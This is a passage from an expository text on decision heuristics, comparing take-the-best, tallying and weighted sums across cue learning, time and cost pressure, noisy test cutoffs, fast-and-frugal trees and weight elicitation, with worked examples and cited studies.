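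The simulations by Katsikopoulos and colleagues suggest that cue directions matter more than cue order when samples are tiny. With two training objects, the accuracy of take-the-best correlated at 0.6 to 0.7 with the number of directions it had right. Its correlation with how well the cues were ranked never exceeded 0.2. Order still matters, since minimalist did much worse than take-the-best. Training on ten objects put the best cue first 56% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

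People may know the cue directions without any training data. Katsikopoulos and colleagues asked 50 Berlin students about 51 cues in ten of the data sets, and the students gave the right direction 67% of the time. The researchers then ran both rules using the direction most students chose for each cue. In seven data sets where the directions were fairly intuitive, both rules got 68% of pairs right, matching or beating the same rules trained on half the data. In the other three, they got about 42% right, which is worse than chance. In one of these three, roads with higher speed limits had fewer accidents.

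### Finding a good cue order

A lexicographic rule can use k cues in k! orders, and each cue can point either way, so there are 2ᵏ × k! possible rules, or about 186 million for the nine city cues. Take-the-best ranks the cues by validity instead of searching all these rules.

However, validity ignores overlap between cues. Suppose there are eight past pairs of houses and three yes/no cues. Nearness to a station separates the first six pairs and is right every time. Size is right in those six pairs but wrong in the last two, so its validity is 75%. Age separates only three pairs. It is wrong in one of the first six but right in the last two, so its validity is 67%. Take-the-best puts size second and gets six of the eight pairs right. A greedy search, which picks the cue that does best on the undecided pairs, puts age second and gets all eight right.

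Schmitt and Martignon (2006), in *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies*, proved that the greedy method always finds a cue order that makes no mistakes if one exists, but that take-the-best may not. When no order is perfect, finding the best one is NP-complete, so no known fast method works for every case. Unless such a method exists, no fast method can guarantee keeping the number of mistakes within a fixed multiple of the minimum. According to *Randomized Algorithms*, the search remains hard when every option has the same number of attribute levels.

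The number of possible cue orders is rarely the main obstacle in practice. Twenty cues have more than two quintillion orders, but the pairs that reach a given cue depend only on which cues came before it, not on their order, so an exact search needs to consider only about a million sets of cues. The larger difficulty is that the best order for past cases may not be the best for new ones, as in the earlier test of all 362,880 orders on the German cities.

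Şimşek and Buckmann compared the greedy order with the validity order at every stage of learning on 63 data sets. They found no difference in 22, usually because a measured cue came first and decided nearly every case. The validity order was better at some stage and never worse in 35, and the reverse was true in four. In the other two, the validity order was better at first, but the greedy order overtook it as the training set grew.

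The house example shows why the simpler method, ranking cues by validity, usually does as well or better on new cases. The greedy search put age second based on two pairs. Ranking by validity uses every pair that a cue separates, so it ranks the later cues on more evidence, though some of that evidence comes from pairs they will never decide.

A better cue order also improves accuracy less than one might expect from the number of possible orders. When Martignon and Hoffrage fitted rules to all 83 cities, the best order got 75.8% of pairs right, the greedy order 75.6%, the validity order 74.2% and a random order 70.0%. Schmitt and Martignon showed that the number of examples needed to learn a good lexicographic rule grows in proportion to the number of cues, as it does for a weighted sum, so lexicographic rules have no general theoretical advantage in learning.

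### Stronger and newer methods

In *Decision Heuristics for Comparison* (2017), Buckmann and Şimşek used 56 data sets to test simple rules against random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible gap. The simple rules were on average only a few percentage points less accurate than the best method, and in many data sets they were the most accurate for at least some training-set sizes. That gap is larger than the 0.4 points between take-the-best and logistic regression in 2015, probably because the 2017 comparison used stronger methods.

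A decision maker also need not choose strictly between lexicographic rules and tallying. *On Learning Decision Heuristics* (Şimşek and Buckmann, 2017) studies how additional training examples change the variance of a rule's estimates, then proposes a family of rules that includes both.

Newer methods for small tables have mostly been compared with logistic regression. *PMLBmini* (Knauer, Grimm and Rodner, 2024) tested four of them against it on 44 two-class tables of 32 to 500 rows. Two of the methods automatically build and combine many models, and the other two, including TabPFN, are neural networks already trained on other tables. Each method's score was the chance that it ranks a random case from one class above a random case from the other, which is a kind of paired comparison.

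Logistic regression, with its weights shrunk towards zero, matched or beat the best of the four newer methods on 16% of the tables and came within 3% of it or better on 55%. On the other 45%, at least one newer method was clearly better. Take-the-best scores about the same as logistic regression on paired comparisons, so it would probably lose to the newer methods on many of these tables too. That inference is uncertain because the benchmark tested a different task and included neither take-the-best nor tallying.

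The benchmark used the 2023 release of TabPFN, and *Nature* published a paper on its successor in 2025, so these results are a poor guide to what current methods can do. The smallest table had 32 rows, about 21 of them for training, so the benchmark also didn't test learning from only a few pairs, which is when tallying did best.

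## Do these rules pay when time is short or each cue is costly?

The tests on real data gave every rule all the time and information it needed. A traveller with a train to catch, or an investor who pays for each report, has less of both. These limits are a second reason to stop early, besides badly estimated weights, because the rule that is most accurate when finished may do poorly when interrupted.

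Suppose the traveller choosing among hotels A to D has time to read only four of the twelve marks. If she calculates weighted sums one hotel at a time, she gets a total of 6.2 for A and reads one mark for B. She has no other total to compare with A's, so her choice is close to a guess. Under the lexicographic rule, she reads the four cleanliness marks and picks A, the cleanest. A is a poor pick here, but over many such lists the cleanest hotel will score higher on average than a random one, because cleanliness carries half the weight.

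She can also add up the weighted sums one attribute at a time, starting with the most important. After four marks she would pick A, as the lexicographic rule does. After eight, the running totals are 5.4, 5.9, 5.8 and 5.0, and she would pick B, which also has the highest full sum. The order in which she reads the marks therefore matters at least as much as whether she adds them up.

### Counting the steps

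Payne, Bettman and Johnson simulated this problem in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1986; journal version 1988). They broke ten rules down into eight kinds of elementary step: reading a value, comparing two values, finding their difference, adding, multiplying, eliminating an option, moving to the next item and announcing the choice. They measured effort by the number of steps. A weighted sum took 28 steps on average for two options with two attributes, and 400 for eight options with eight attributes. Averaged over all problem sizes, it took 160 steps and the lexicographic rule took 60.

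Time pressure was modeled as a limit of 150, 100 or 50 steps. This treats every step as equally long, which Payne and colleagues call an oversimplification. Multiplying surely takes people longer than reading, so the step limit probably makes the weighted sum look better than it would under real time pressure.

When the steps ran out, the program chose the best option so far for rules that keep a score, and a random remaining option for lexicographic and elimination rules. It computed the weighted sum one option at a time. A score of 100% meant choosing the option with the highest weighted sum, and 0% meant doing no better than a random choice. No rule could therefore beat a finished weighted sum, and the weights contained no error, so the simulation measures only the accuracy lost by not finishing.

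The spread of the weights also varied. In problems that Payne and colleagues later gave to people, a typical narrow set was 0.22, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.28, and a typical wide set was 0.03, 0.02, 0.09 and 0.86. The table shows the scores for lists that could include dominated options.

| Rule | Narrow spread: 150 steps | 100 | 50 | Wide spread: 150 steps | 100 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 91% | 80% | 28% | 91% | 80% | 28% |
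| Sum with equal weights | 88% | 82% | 72% | 66% | 65% | 55% |
| Lexicographic | 70% | 69% | 47% | 90% | 90% | 59% |
| Elimination by aspects | 70% | 68% | 49% | 76% | 73% | 65% |
| Elimination, then weighted sum | 86% | 79% | 43% | 86% | 82% | 48% |

With 150 steps, the weighted sum did at least as well as every other rule. With 100, the lexicographic rule beat the weighted sum by ten points when the spread was wide, but trailed it by 11 when the spread was narrow. With 50, the weighted sum's performance fell sharply. In the largest problems it needed about 50 steps per option, so it could score only one of the eight.

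A time limit alone did not favour non-compensatory rules. When the spread was narrow, the sum with equal weights won at 50 steps. This rule is compensatory but saves effort by skipping the multiplication. Elimination by aspects won when the spread was wide. Tallying by pairwise comparison took nearly as many steps as weighing and scored only 23% and 17% at the tightest limit.

The result changed when Payne and colleagues removed the dominated options, leaving only lists with trade-offs. At 50 steps, equal weights scored 26% with a narrow spread and 18% with a wide one, while the lexicographic rule scored 48% and 60%. Screening options before weighing them was a good compromise at 100 steps but not at 50. With three or fewer options, this combined rule skips the screening and starts as a weighted sum.

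Delay can also cost money directly, as when a price rises while the buyer deliberates. In the simulations of *When time is money*, the lexicographic rule was very attractive under this kind of pressure. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* used an automatic search, without a predefined list of rules, to find those that give the best results for the effort they take in different settings. The search found both take-the-best and the weighted sum.

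### Do people change rules against the clock?

Payne and colleagues then gave 16 students at Duke University sets of four gambles with prizes of up to $9.99. The screen hid each probability and prize in a box that opened when the student moved the mouse over it. Half the choices had a 15-second limit. Under the limit, students opened 17 boxes per choice instead of 35, and spent 0.49 seconds on each instead of 0.67.

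Their order of search changed much less. Payne and colleagues scored it from −1, for someone who always compares options on one attribute before moving to the next, to +1, for someone who always reads all of one option before moving to the next. The time limit moved the average from −0.22 to −0.28, just short of significance at the 5% level. Making the probabilities, which act as the weights, more uneven had a far larger effect, moving it from −0.12 to −0.37.

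The limit hurt accuracy only in the first half of the session, when students scored 33% with it and 63% without it, on the same scale as the simulation. In the second half they scored 63% with it and 61% without it. Ten other students, who had 25 seconds, read faster but did not change their order of search. Payne and colleagues suggest that people first speed up, then read less, and change rules only as a last resort. That is plausible, but it rests on comparing two small groups.

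In *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993), the same three authors proposed a general account in which people choose a rule by balancing effort against accuracy.

### When each cue has a price

Other experiments charge participants for information instead of limiting their time. In a 2000 experiment by the psychologist Arndt Bröder, participants played stockbrokers predicting which of two shares would earn more, and could buy up to four yes/no cues about the companies. About 65% of participants chose as take-the-best would when cues were expensive, compared with about 15% when cues were cheap or free. But participants could buy the cues only in order of validity, which made take-the-best easier to follow.

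Newell and Shanks removed that restriction in *Take the Best or Look at the Rest?* (2003). Each cue cost 1p, cue validities ranged from 0.69 to 0.80, and a correct prediction paid one group 5p and the other 10p. By their count, six of the eight people in the 5p group rarely bought another cue after finding one on which the shares differed, compared with one of the eight in the 10p group. Only one of the 16 followed take-the-best in nearly every respect, including the order in which they bought cues.

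The costs and win rates in this task suggest that people do not switch when it pays, although these shares suggest that they do. Stopping at the first difference takes 208 purchases over the 120 test pairs, costs £2.08 and wins roughly three pairs in four. Buying all four cues every time costs £4.80 and wins hardly more often, while guessing costs nothing and wins half the time.

| Approximate profit over 120 pairs | 5p prize | 10p prize |
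|---|---|---|
| Guess without buying | £3.00 | £6.00 |
| Take-the-best | £2.40 | £6.90 |
| Buy all four cues | −£0.30 | £4.20 |

Take-the-best was therefore the most profitable of the three for the 10p group, but almost nobody in that group used it. In the 5p group, the best policy was to buy nothing, and two people did guess on most pairs. The rest seem to have reacted to the price of a cue rather than to what it would earn them.

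In a second experiment, Newell and Shanks kept the 5p prize and told 12 people how the cues ranked. About half then behaved as take-the-best predicts. In a third, with 24 people, they removed chance from the outcome, so that the share with the better cues always won. Take-the-best was right in 93% of pairs and earned about £3.50, against £3.00 for guessing and £1.20 for buying every cue. Newell and Shanks reported that 75% of people used take-the-best, but this seems to count only the 16 who bought cues in the right order, and one of the 12 users among them mostly guessed. Two participants were equally accurate, but the one who bought every cue earned 75p, while the one who never bought an unnecessary cue earned £3.47.

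A better test keeps the price of a cue fixed and changes how much the later cues are worth. *Challenging some common beliefs* (Bröder and Newell, 2008) reviews 11 conditions of this kind, including Bröder's 2003 experiments. Participants used take-the-best more in conditions where it earned more relative to a weighted sum, with a correlation of 0.83. Most people chose the more profitable rule, though a sizeable minority in every condition did not.

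That flexibility applies to people who are new to a task. When Bröder and a colleague changed the payoffs after participants had settled into a rule, most kept the old one, and a hint about the change hardly helped. Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, offer a theory that would explain this, in which people learn which rule to use by reinforcement. Each success raises what a person expects from the rule she just used, and each failure lowers it. After enough practice she will usually use the rule that does best, but she will keep preferring a rule with a long record of success for some time after it stops working well.

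People also usually seem to start out cautious. Bröder and Newell describe another experiment in which 38% of participants kept buying a useless cue. They conjecture that people feel safer with all the information and have to learn that they can ignore some of it.

### Why choices alone cannot settle which rule people use

Researchers cannot observe which rule someone uses, so these percentages depend on how they infer it. In the share task, by Newell and Shanks's count, take-the-best and the full weighted sum lead to different choices in only eight of the 120 pairs, so researchers can't tell from the other 112 which of the two a person follows.

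Kohli and Jedidi inferred rules from people's preferences among personal computers. Two-thirds of participants fitted some kind of lexicographic rule, but only one in five participants fitted the standard one. The rest of the two-thirds fitted one of two variants that Kohli and Jedidi introduced, so the estimate depends heavily on what counts as lexicographic. The results also don't rule out weighing, because a weighted sum with steep enough weights makes the same choices as each of these rules.

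Choosers who look at only one attribute can also be mistaken for users of a weighted sum. Atun, de Gardelle and Usher (2026), in *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions*, simulated choosers who look at one attribute per choice, drawn at random in proportion to its weight. A traveller who gives cleanliness a weight of 0.5, location 0.3 and price 0.2 would decide by cleanliness in 50% of choices, by location in 30% and by price in 20%. Each choice ignores two attributes, but a regression on many choices gives weights close to the weighted sum's. With three attributes, this rule picks the option with the higher weighted sum only 73% of the time. If the chooser skips any attribute on which the options are less than about three points apart, the figure rises to 83%, about as accurate as people are. A standard classification test labelled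 85% of these simulated choosers as users of a weighted sum.

Response times can separate the two. Take two pairs of job candidates, with weights in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1.

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Most important attribute | 8 against 2 | 6 against 4 |
| Second attribute | 2 against 8 | 4 against 6 |
| Third attribute | 2 against 6 | 2 against 2 |
| Lead on the weighted average | 0.33 | 0.33 |

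Someone who weighs every attribute should find the two pairs equally hard. Someone who looks at only one attribute sees a gap of four or six points in the first pair and of two or none in the second, so she should decide faster on the first. People chose quickly in Atun and colleagues' experiment, but their response times did not fit the one-attribute rule. In an earlier experiment that Atun and colleagues cite, people could get about 85% of such choices right in under two seconds.

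This weakens the argument that these rules save effort. Counting steps assumes that people handle one piece of information at a time, which is reasonable when they must uncover or buy each piece. When they can see all the information, they seem able to weigh several pieces at once. Newell and Shanks found this difference within the same people. On the eight pairs where the rules predict different choices, 11 of 24 participants followed take-the-best every time when they had to buy cues one by one, but only two did when they saw all the cues together on paper.

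Records of which cues people look up are not conclusive either. In *Neural Signatures of Rational and Heuristic Choice Strategies*, the number of cues participants looked up did not reveal whether their choices fitted take-the-best or a weighted sum. Bröder and Newell add that people may not switch between separate rules at all. They may instead collect evidence until one option's lead passes a threshold, in which case their choices would look like take-the-best when the threshold is low and like a weighted sum when it is high. Bröder and Newell conclude that the data could not distinguish a change of rule from a change of threshold.

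### Theories found by an automated system

*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoCog, a system built from language models that searches for better theories rather than comparing decision rules. AutoCog writes theories as computer programs, designs experiments for which two theories make different predictions, recruits participants online, and revises the theory that predicted worse. Participants choose between two products using ratings from experts whose reliability they know.

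With yes/no ratings, the system started from take-the-best and the weighted sum and ran ten experiments with 250 people. The best theory it produced weights each cue by its validity raised to a power. A power of 0 makes all weights equal, which is tallying, and a power of 1 gives the ordinary weighted sum. Validities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 raised to the fifth power become 0.59, 0.33, 0.17 and 0.08. These weights are non-compensatory, so the weighted sum makes the same choices as take-the-best. The theory therefore covers all three rules by varying the power, which can differ from person to person.

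Jagadish and colleagues tested this theory on an older study that the system had not used. The average squared gap between the predicted and actual shares of people choosing an option was 0.038 for the theory, compared with 0.054 for the weighted sum, 0.076 for take-the-best and 0.078 for tallying. The theory's error was much smaller than those of the two simpler rules, but only modestly smaller than the weighted sum's given the uncertainty in both figures.

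With graded ratings, the system started from take-the-best and tallying and dropped both within two rounds. It settled on a weighted sum with diminishing returns, in which the step from a rating of 0 to 1 counts for more than the step from 4 to 5. Jagadish and colleagues then registered their predictions and tested them on new participants. When this theory and an older rule predicted different choices, people's choices matched the new theory more often, by 27 percentage points against take-the-best, 26 against the plain weighted sum and 36 against tallying. When one option had a one-point advantage low on the scale and the other had an equal advantage high on the scale, people chose the first 58% of the time.

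The participants saw all the ratings at once and for free. Earlier experiments under these conditions also found few people using take-the-best. The system has not yet run the same search with a price on each rating or a time limit.

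## What happens when the readings themselves are unreliable?

Hogarth and Karelaia added noise to the outcomes in their simulations but kept the cue readings exact. Errors in the readings hurt cutoff rules more than weighted sums, because some of the errors cancel in a sum, while any one of them can push a reading across its cutoff and change the decision.

Suppose a job applicant must reach a cutoff on each of five tests. Her true score on every test is one standard error above the cutoff, where the standard error is the typical size of the error in one reading. If the errors follow a normal distribution, she passes any one test with probability 0.84. If the errors are also independent across tests, she passes all five with probability 0.84⁵, or 0.42, so she will probably be rejected even though she meets every requirement.

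An employer who compares the average of the five scores with the average cutoff would accept her with probability 0.99. The error in an average of five readings is 1/√5 as large as the error in one, so her true average is 2.2 standard errors above the cutoff.

Correlated errors narrow the gap between the two rules' pass rates. If the applicant is ill on the day, all her scores drop, and averaging cannot remove the drop. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, her probability of passing is 0.59 if she must meet all five cutoffs and 0.90 if she is judged on the average. If the errors were identical, both probabilities would be 0.84.

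An applicant's true scores might be one standard error above the cutoff on four tests but two standard errors below it on the fifth, which measures something essential, such as a driver's eyesight. He would pass all five cutoffs 1% of the time, but his average would pass 81% of the time. With error-free tests, his average would pass every time, because his true average is above the cutoff. More precise tests reduce the errors from using separate cutoffs, but preventing this error requires a rule other than averaging.

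### The arithmetic of combining tests

The risk of a false alarm grows with the number of triggers in the same way. If a monitor has six independent triggers and each goes off falsely in 3% of cases, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.97⁶, or about 17%.

The general formulas follow from multiplying probabilities. Let test i have sensitivity seᵢ and specificity spᵢ, and suppose that the tests err independently, both among real cases and among non-cases. If a person is flagged only when all k tests are positive, every test must catch a real case, and every test must be wrong to flag a non-case:

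sensitivity = se₁ × se₂ × … × seₖ
specificity = 1 − (1 − sp₁)(1 − sp₂) … (1 − spₖ).

If any positive test is enough, a real case escapes only when every test misses it, and a non-case must be cleared by every test:

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − se₁)(1 − se₂) … (1 − seₖ)
specificity = sp₁ × sp₂ × … × spₖ.

Among 1,000 people, 50 of whom are real cases, a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% would find 40 cases and raise 95 false alarms. With two such tests whose errors are independent, requiring both to be positive would find 32 cases and raise about 10 false alarms, while accepting either would find 48 and raise about 180.

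Correlated errors make the "both" and "either" rules perform more like a single test. If the two tests' errors correlate at 0.5, the sensitivity of "both" rises from 64% to 72% and that of "either" falls from 96% to 88%. The false-alarm rate under "both" also rises, from 1% to 5.5%, which matters more to anyone who requires two positives to avoid false alarms. Two tests that share a sensor, a laboratory or an examiner are therefore less useful together than the formulas suggest.

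### Choosing pupils and passing students

American schools often choose children for gifted programmes in two stages. Teachers nominate pupils, and only the nominated pupils take an ability test. An employer who interviews only the applicants who pass a written test uses the same design, which personnel specialists call multiple hurdles.

McBee, Peters and Miller (2016), in *The Impact of the Nomination Stage on Gifted Program Identification*, calculated how many children such a system misses. They began with a single test that every pupil takes. Its reliability is the share of variation in scores that comes from true differences between pupils. With a reliability of 0.95, which few tests reach, a school that admits the top tenth of scorers finds 84% of the pupils whose true scores are in the top tenth. With a reliability of 0.70, it finds 60%.

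These figures come from an earlier paper by McBee, Peters and Waterman (2014), which also studied the "and", "or" and "mean" rules for combining several tests. The table uses the same model to compare the three rules. It assumes 1,000 pupils, of whom 100 truly belong in the top tenth, and two tests of the same ability with independent errors and a reliability of 0.90 each.

| Rule | Admitted | Rightly | Wrongly |
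|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth on one test | 100 | 78 | 22 |
| Top tenth on both tests ("and") | 69 | 64 | 5 |
| Top tenth on either test ("or") | 131 | 91 | 40 |
| Top tenth on the average ("mean") | 100 | 84 | 16 |

Averaging the tests produces fewer mistakes of both kinds than using one test, while "and" and "or" each reduce one kind but increase the other. But much of the gap between "and" and the average comes from where the cutoffs are set. If the school lowers the cutoff on each test to the top 14%, "and" also admits 100 pupils, 82 of them correctly, only two fewer than with the average.

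A nomination stage is an "and" rule with a weak first test. It can never raise sensitivity, because a pupil the teacher overlooks never takes the second test. Even a published rating scale that McBee and colleagues chose for its good research base correlated at only 0.48 to 0.73 with three ability tests. If teachers nominate only pupils they judge to be in the top tenth, the system's sensitivity can easily fall to 30–40%, however good the ability test is. If they nominate everyone they judge above average, sensitivity stays reasonable even with fairly poor judgments, but the school has to test about half its pupils.

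Those results depend on a model, since nobody can observe a child's true score. Data from school districts support the worry about the first hurdle. The National Center for Research on Gifted Education, in *Improving Identification Practices in Gifted Education*, attributes between 10% and 25% of the variation in teachers' ratings to which teacher did the rating. Fewer than a third of the pupils in the top tenth on ability were also in the top tenth on the ratings, and almost 30% were outside the top 30% on the ratings. Not all of this disagreement is error, because a teacher may be rating something the ability test leaves out, such as creativity.

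In *How you identify determines who you identify*, Long, Peters and colleagues (2026) applied 64 possible selection systems to the records of 40,834 pupils in seven districts. "Or" rules and teacher ratings increased the number of pupils selected from under-represented groups the most, but the pupils they selected had lower average ability and achievement, and varied more in both. Rules that gave similar averages often selected very different pupils.

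Medical schools face the same problem when a student must pass each of several exams. Douglas developed a way to estimate how often such decisions are wrong, first in a 2007 dissertation and then with Mislevy in *Estimating Classification Accuracy for Complex Decision Rules Based on Multiple Scores* (2010). The analyst fits a model of measurement error to the real scores, simulates scores the same people might have got, and counts how often the decision based on the simulated scores matches the decision based on their true scores. The method works for any rule, including those that combine "and" and "or" conditions.

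Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, applied it to 147 students at Heidelberg who had to pass two written exams and a practical one. Each exam had a reliability above 0.75. Using the model, they estimated that 2.3% of students truly fell short in at least one subject. The table scales their results to 10,000 students.

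| Students who fail | Truly fall short (232) | Truly meet the standard (9,768) |
|---|---|---|
| No retakes | 192 | 340 |
| Up to two retakes of each exam | 108 | 22 |

Without retakes, the three exams catch most of the students who fall short, but nearly two-thirds of those who fail deserve to pass. Retakes apply an "or" rule to the attempts at each exam, which almost eliminates unfair failures but lets more than half of the weak students pass. Möltner and colleagues assumed that students learn nothing between attempts, so the real figures for retakes are probably better.

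The study also tested a common warning that the least reliable exam controls the result when students must pass every part. After correcting for chance agreement, the combined decision was about as accurate as the best single exam. The underlying difficulty was that few students fail. When only 2% do, most of them score close to the pass mark, where a small error can change the result.

Adding more cutoffs puts more people close to one. In *The Importance of Thinking Multivariately When Setting Subscale Cutoff Scores*, Kroc and Olvera Astivia (2021) set a cutoff one standard deviation below the mean on each part of a test, and called a result unreliable if a score within 0.2 standard deviations of a cutoff could decide it. About 9% of people had unreliable results with one part and 16% with two uncorrelated parts, but only 10% with two parts that correlated at 0.85.

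They conclude that with enough parts, virtually everyone's result becomes unreliable, but this is true only of the people who pass. When the parts are uncorrelated, the share of all test-takers in the doubtful zone peaks at about 24% with six parts and then shrinks, because nearly everyone fails some part by a wide margin. Among those who pass, the share keeps growing and reaches about half with ten parts. Their advice to set the cutoffs jointly, rather than one part at a time, still holds.

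### When the first cue is the unreliable one

A lexicographic rule rarely reaches its later cues, so errors in them do little damage, but nothing offsets an error in the first cue. Suppose someone misreads each yes/no cue 10% of the time. When two options actually tie on the first cue, their readings will still differ in 18% of pairs, and the rule will then choose based on a difference that does not exist. The same misreading would also distort a weighted sum, but later cues could outweigh it unless the weights are non-compensatory.

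In a fast-and-frugal tree, the effect of an unreliable first cue depends on which answer leads to an immediate decision. If a positive answer raises the alarm at once, later questions can't correct a false positive, so the tree's specificity can't be higher than the first cue's. If a negative answer clears the person at once, later questions can't recover a missed case, so the tree's sensitivity can't be higher than the first cue's.

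Signal detection theory measures separately how well an observer can tell cases from non-cases and how willing the observer is to raise the alarm. In *A Signal-Detection Analysis of Fast-and-Frugal Trees*, Luan, Schooler and Gigerenzer (2011) show that a tree's sequence of exits determines how readily it raises the alarm.

The table gives the four possible trees with three questions. Each question has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and the errors are independent. The last row adds a non-tree rule for comparison.

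| Exits at the first two questions | Real cases flagged | Non-cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm, alarm | 99% | 49% |
| Alarm, clear | 93% | 23% |
| Clear, alarm | 77% | 7% |
| Clear, clear | 51% | 1% |
| No tree: flag if any two answers are positive | 90% | 10% |

Ranked by how many real cases they catch or how many false alarms they raise, the four trees always fall in the same order, whatever the quality of the cues. Two trees that use the same questions in the same order treat everyone identically until the first question where their exits differ. At that question, one tree flags everyone who answers positively, while the other clears everyone who answers negatively and so can flag only people who answered positively. The first tree therefore flags everyone the second flags, so it catches at least as many real cases and raises at least as many false alarms.

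Later exits cannot reverse this, however many there are. With five questions of the same quality as before, a tree with an alarm exit followed by three clear exits flags 88% of real cases and 20% of non-cases, while a tree with a clear exit followed by three alarm exits flags 80% of real cases and 12% of non-cases.

Luan and colleagues then measured how well trees separate cases from non-cases, using d′, the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. In a tree with three questions, only the choice of first cue affects d′, and putting a weaker cue first lowers it. If both early exits lead to the same verdict, even that choice makes no difference.

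Across 6,006 combinations of cue quality, correlation and cutoffs, the trees had an average d′ of 1.94, compared with 1.92 for a majority vote of the three cues and 2.37 for an ideal observer that weighs every reading correctly. The trees used an average of 1.75 cues, against 2.36 for the majority vote and three for the ideal observer. The trees' average d′ fell from 2.17 with uncorrelated cues to 1.76 when the cues correlated at 0.6. When the models had to learn about the cues from examples, the ideal observer needed about 200 cases to overtake the trees.

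These averages pool the four kinds of tree, and d′ doesn't measure how well a rule balances misses and false alarms. In the table above, the majority vote makes fewer mistakes than any tree if cases and non-cases are equally common. A tree is more useful when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, because its exits can be rearranged to make that mistake rarer, and the majority vote has no exits.

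### Remedies for noisy cutoffs

We can test the usual remedies on the two job applicants from the start of the section. The table gives each applicant's chance of passing, assuming the errors are independent.

| Rule | One standard error above all five cutoffs | Above four, two standard errors below the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Pass all five tests | 42% | 1% |
| Pass on the average | 99% | 81% |
| Pass any four tests | 82% | 51% |
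| Pass all five, with one retest after each failure | 88% | 4% |
| Pass all five, with every cutoff one standard error lower | 89% | 14% |
| Pass all five, averaging four readings of each test | 89% | under 0.1% |

Averaging repeated readings is the only remedy in the table that helps the qualified applicant without also helping the other applicant, but it takes 20 tests instead of five. Retesting only after a failure gives the qualified applicant almost the same chance of passing and adds less than one test on average.

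The drawback of retests is that they pass more applicants who fall just short of the cutoff. An applicant who is one standard error short on one test passes 8% of the time without retests and 26% with them. The Heidelberg exams follow this pattern. Averaging the two scores instead of counting the better one reduces this effect.

If an alarm sounds only when one of its six triggers gives two positive readings, rather than one, the false-alarm rate falls from 17% to about 0.5%. But a trigger that catches 80% of real cases on one reading would catch only 64% when two are required. These figures assume that the two readings are independent, and a sensor that has slipped out of place will probably be wrong both times.

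Lowering the cutoffs suits an early hurdle, because a later test can still reject people who should not have passed. McBee and colleagues recommend a generous nomination stage for this reason. At a final hurdle, a margin around the cutoff can instead identify people who need another look. *Longitudinal Stability of Reading Difficulties* describes a study of 44 children, 22 of whom had reading difficulties in fourth grade. The researchers classed seven of those 22 as borderline. With a hard cutoff, some such children could move in and out of the reading-difficulty category without any change in how well they read.

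Requiring any four of five passes (a k-of-n rule) allows for one unlucky reading, but it also allows one real failure, so it is a poor choice if any single requirement is essential. The weaker applicant in the table passes half the time under this rule.

Hogarth and Karelaia describe a similar remedy for a lexicographic rule with a doubtful first cue. Their rule, called CONF, takes the cues in order but stops only when a second cue confirms the choice. With three cues, it picks whichever option two of them favour, so the order affects only how soon it stops, and the chooser does not need to know which cue is best. If the second and third cues are each right 60% of the time and all errors are independent, waiting for confirmation beats trusting the first cue only when the first cue is right less than 69% of the time. If the first cue is right 90% of the time, confirmation lowers accuracy to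 79%.

The remaining remedy is to choose the first cue by how well its readings separate the options, not by how important the underlying quantity is. Suppose one cue would have a d′ of 2.0 if measured exactly, and another, which is easy to measure exactly, has a d′ of 1.6. If the error in reading the first is as large as the natural variation within each group, its d′ falls to 2.0/√2, or about 1.4, and the other cue should go first. An order based on past readings already accounts for this error if future readings are equally noisy, but an order based on experts' views of what matters most may not.

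## Do these rules help when trade-offs between values cannot be measured?

Averaging repeated readings reduces their errors because the readings measure a true value. Preference weights have no true value to check them against. If other questions had led the traveller to put a weight of 0.4 on cleanliness instead of 0.5, with the rest still split three to two between location and price, she would book hotel D instead of B. A rule that needs only an order of importance, or a minimum, looks safer here.

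### How analysts turn values into weights

The simplest method is to ask how important each attribute is and use the answers as weights. In swing weighting, the traveller instead imagines a hotel that scores 0 on every attribute and says which score she would raise to 10 first. If she picks cleanliness, that improvement gets 100 points, and she might then give 60 to the same improvement in location and 40 to price. Dividing each by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

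The trade-off method asks for a number that makes two options equally good. One hotel has 10 for cleanliness and 0 for price, and the other has 10 for price. If she says the second needs a 6 for cleanliness, then four points of cleanliness are worth ten points of price:

4 × w(cleanliness) = 10 × w(price).

The weights are therefore in the ratio 5 to 2. A similar question about location completes the set.

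Analysts can also infer weights by showing someone many pairs of options and looking for the weights that best reproduce her choices. Researchers use this method to design automated rules for decisions such as who should receive a donated kidney, as Flanigan and Si (2026) describe in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*.

If people carried fixed weights in their heads, all these methods would give the same answer. In practice, even small changes within one method can change the weights. In the trade-off method, for example, the analyst must choose a reference attribute to compare the others with. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) had 336 people weigh three attributes of apartments. The weights shifted significantly depending on whether the reference was the most or the least important attribute.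 Using both as references reduced this effect.

### The same attribute over a different range

The importance of price can't be determined without knowing the range of prices on offer. Price may be a traveller's most important criterion when rooms cost between $50 and $500, but hardly matter when they cost between $100 and $102. If the analyst scores the cheapest option 10 and the most expensive 0, the weight on price should be proportional to the difference between their prices.

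Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found that people adjust their weights too little when attribute ranges change. On an index from 0 (no adjustment) to 1 (full adjustment), the average was 0.34, according to Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*. The amount of adjustment depends heavily on how the weights are elicited. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, found an index of 0.12 for direct ratings of importance, 0.62 for swing weighting and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-offs.

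Monat uses the example of a buyer choosing among three cars to show how much this can matter. The Accord costs $16,100, the Saturn $16,000 and the Cavalier $15,900. The Accord is the best on fuel economy, performance and style. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and the other attributes 0.1 each, and the analyst scores each attribute from 0 for the worst car to 10 for the best.

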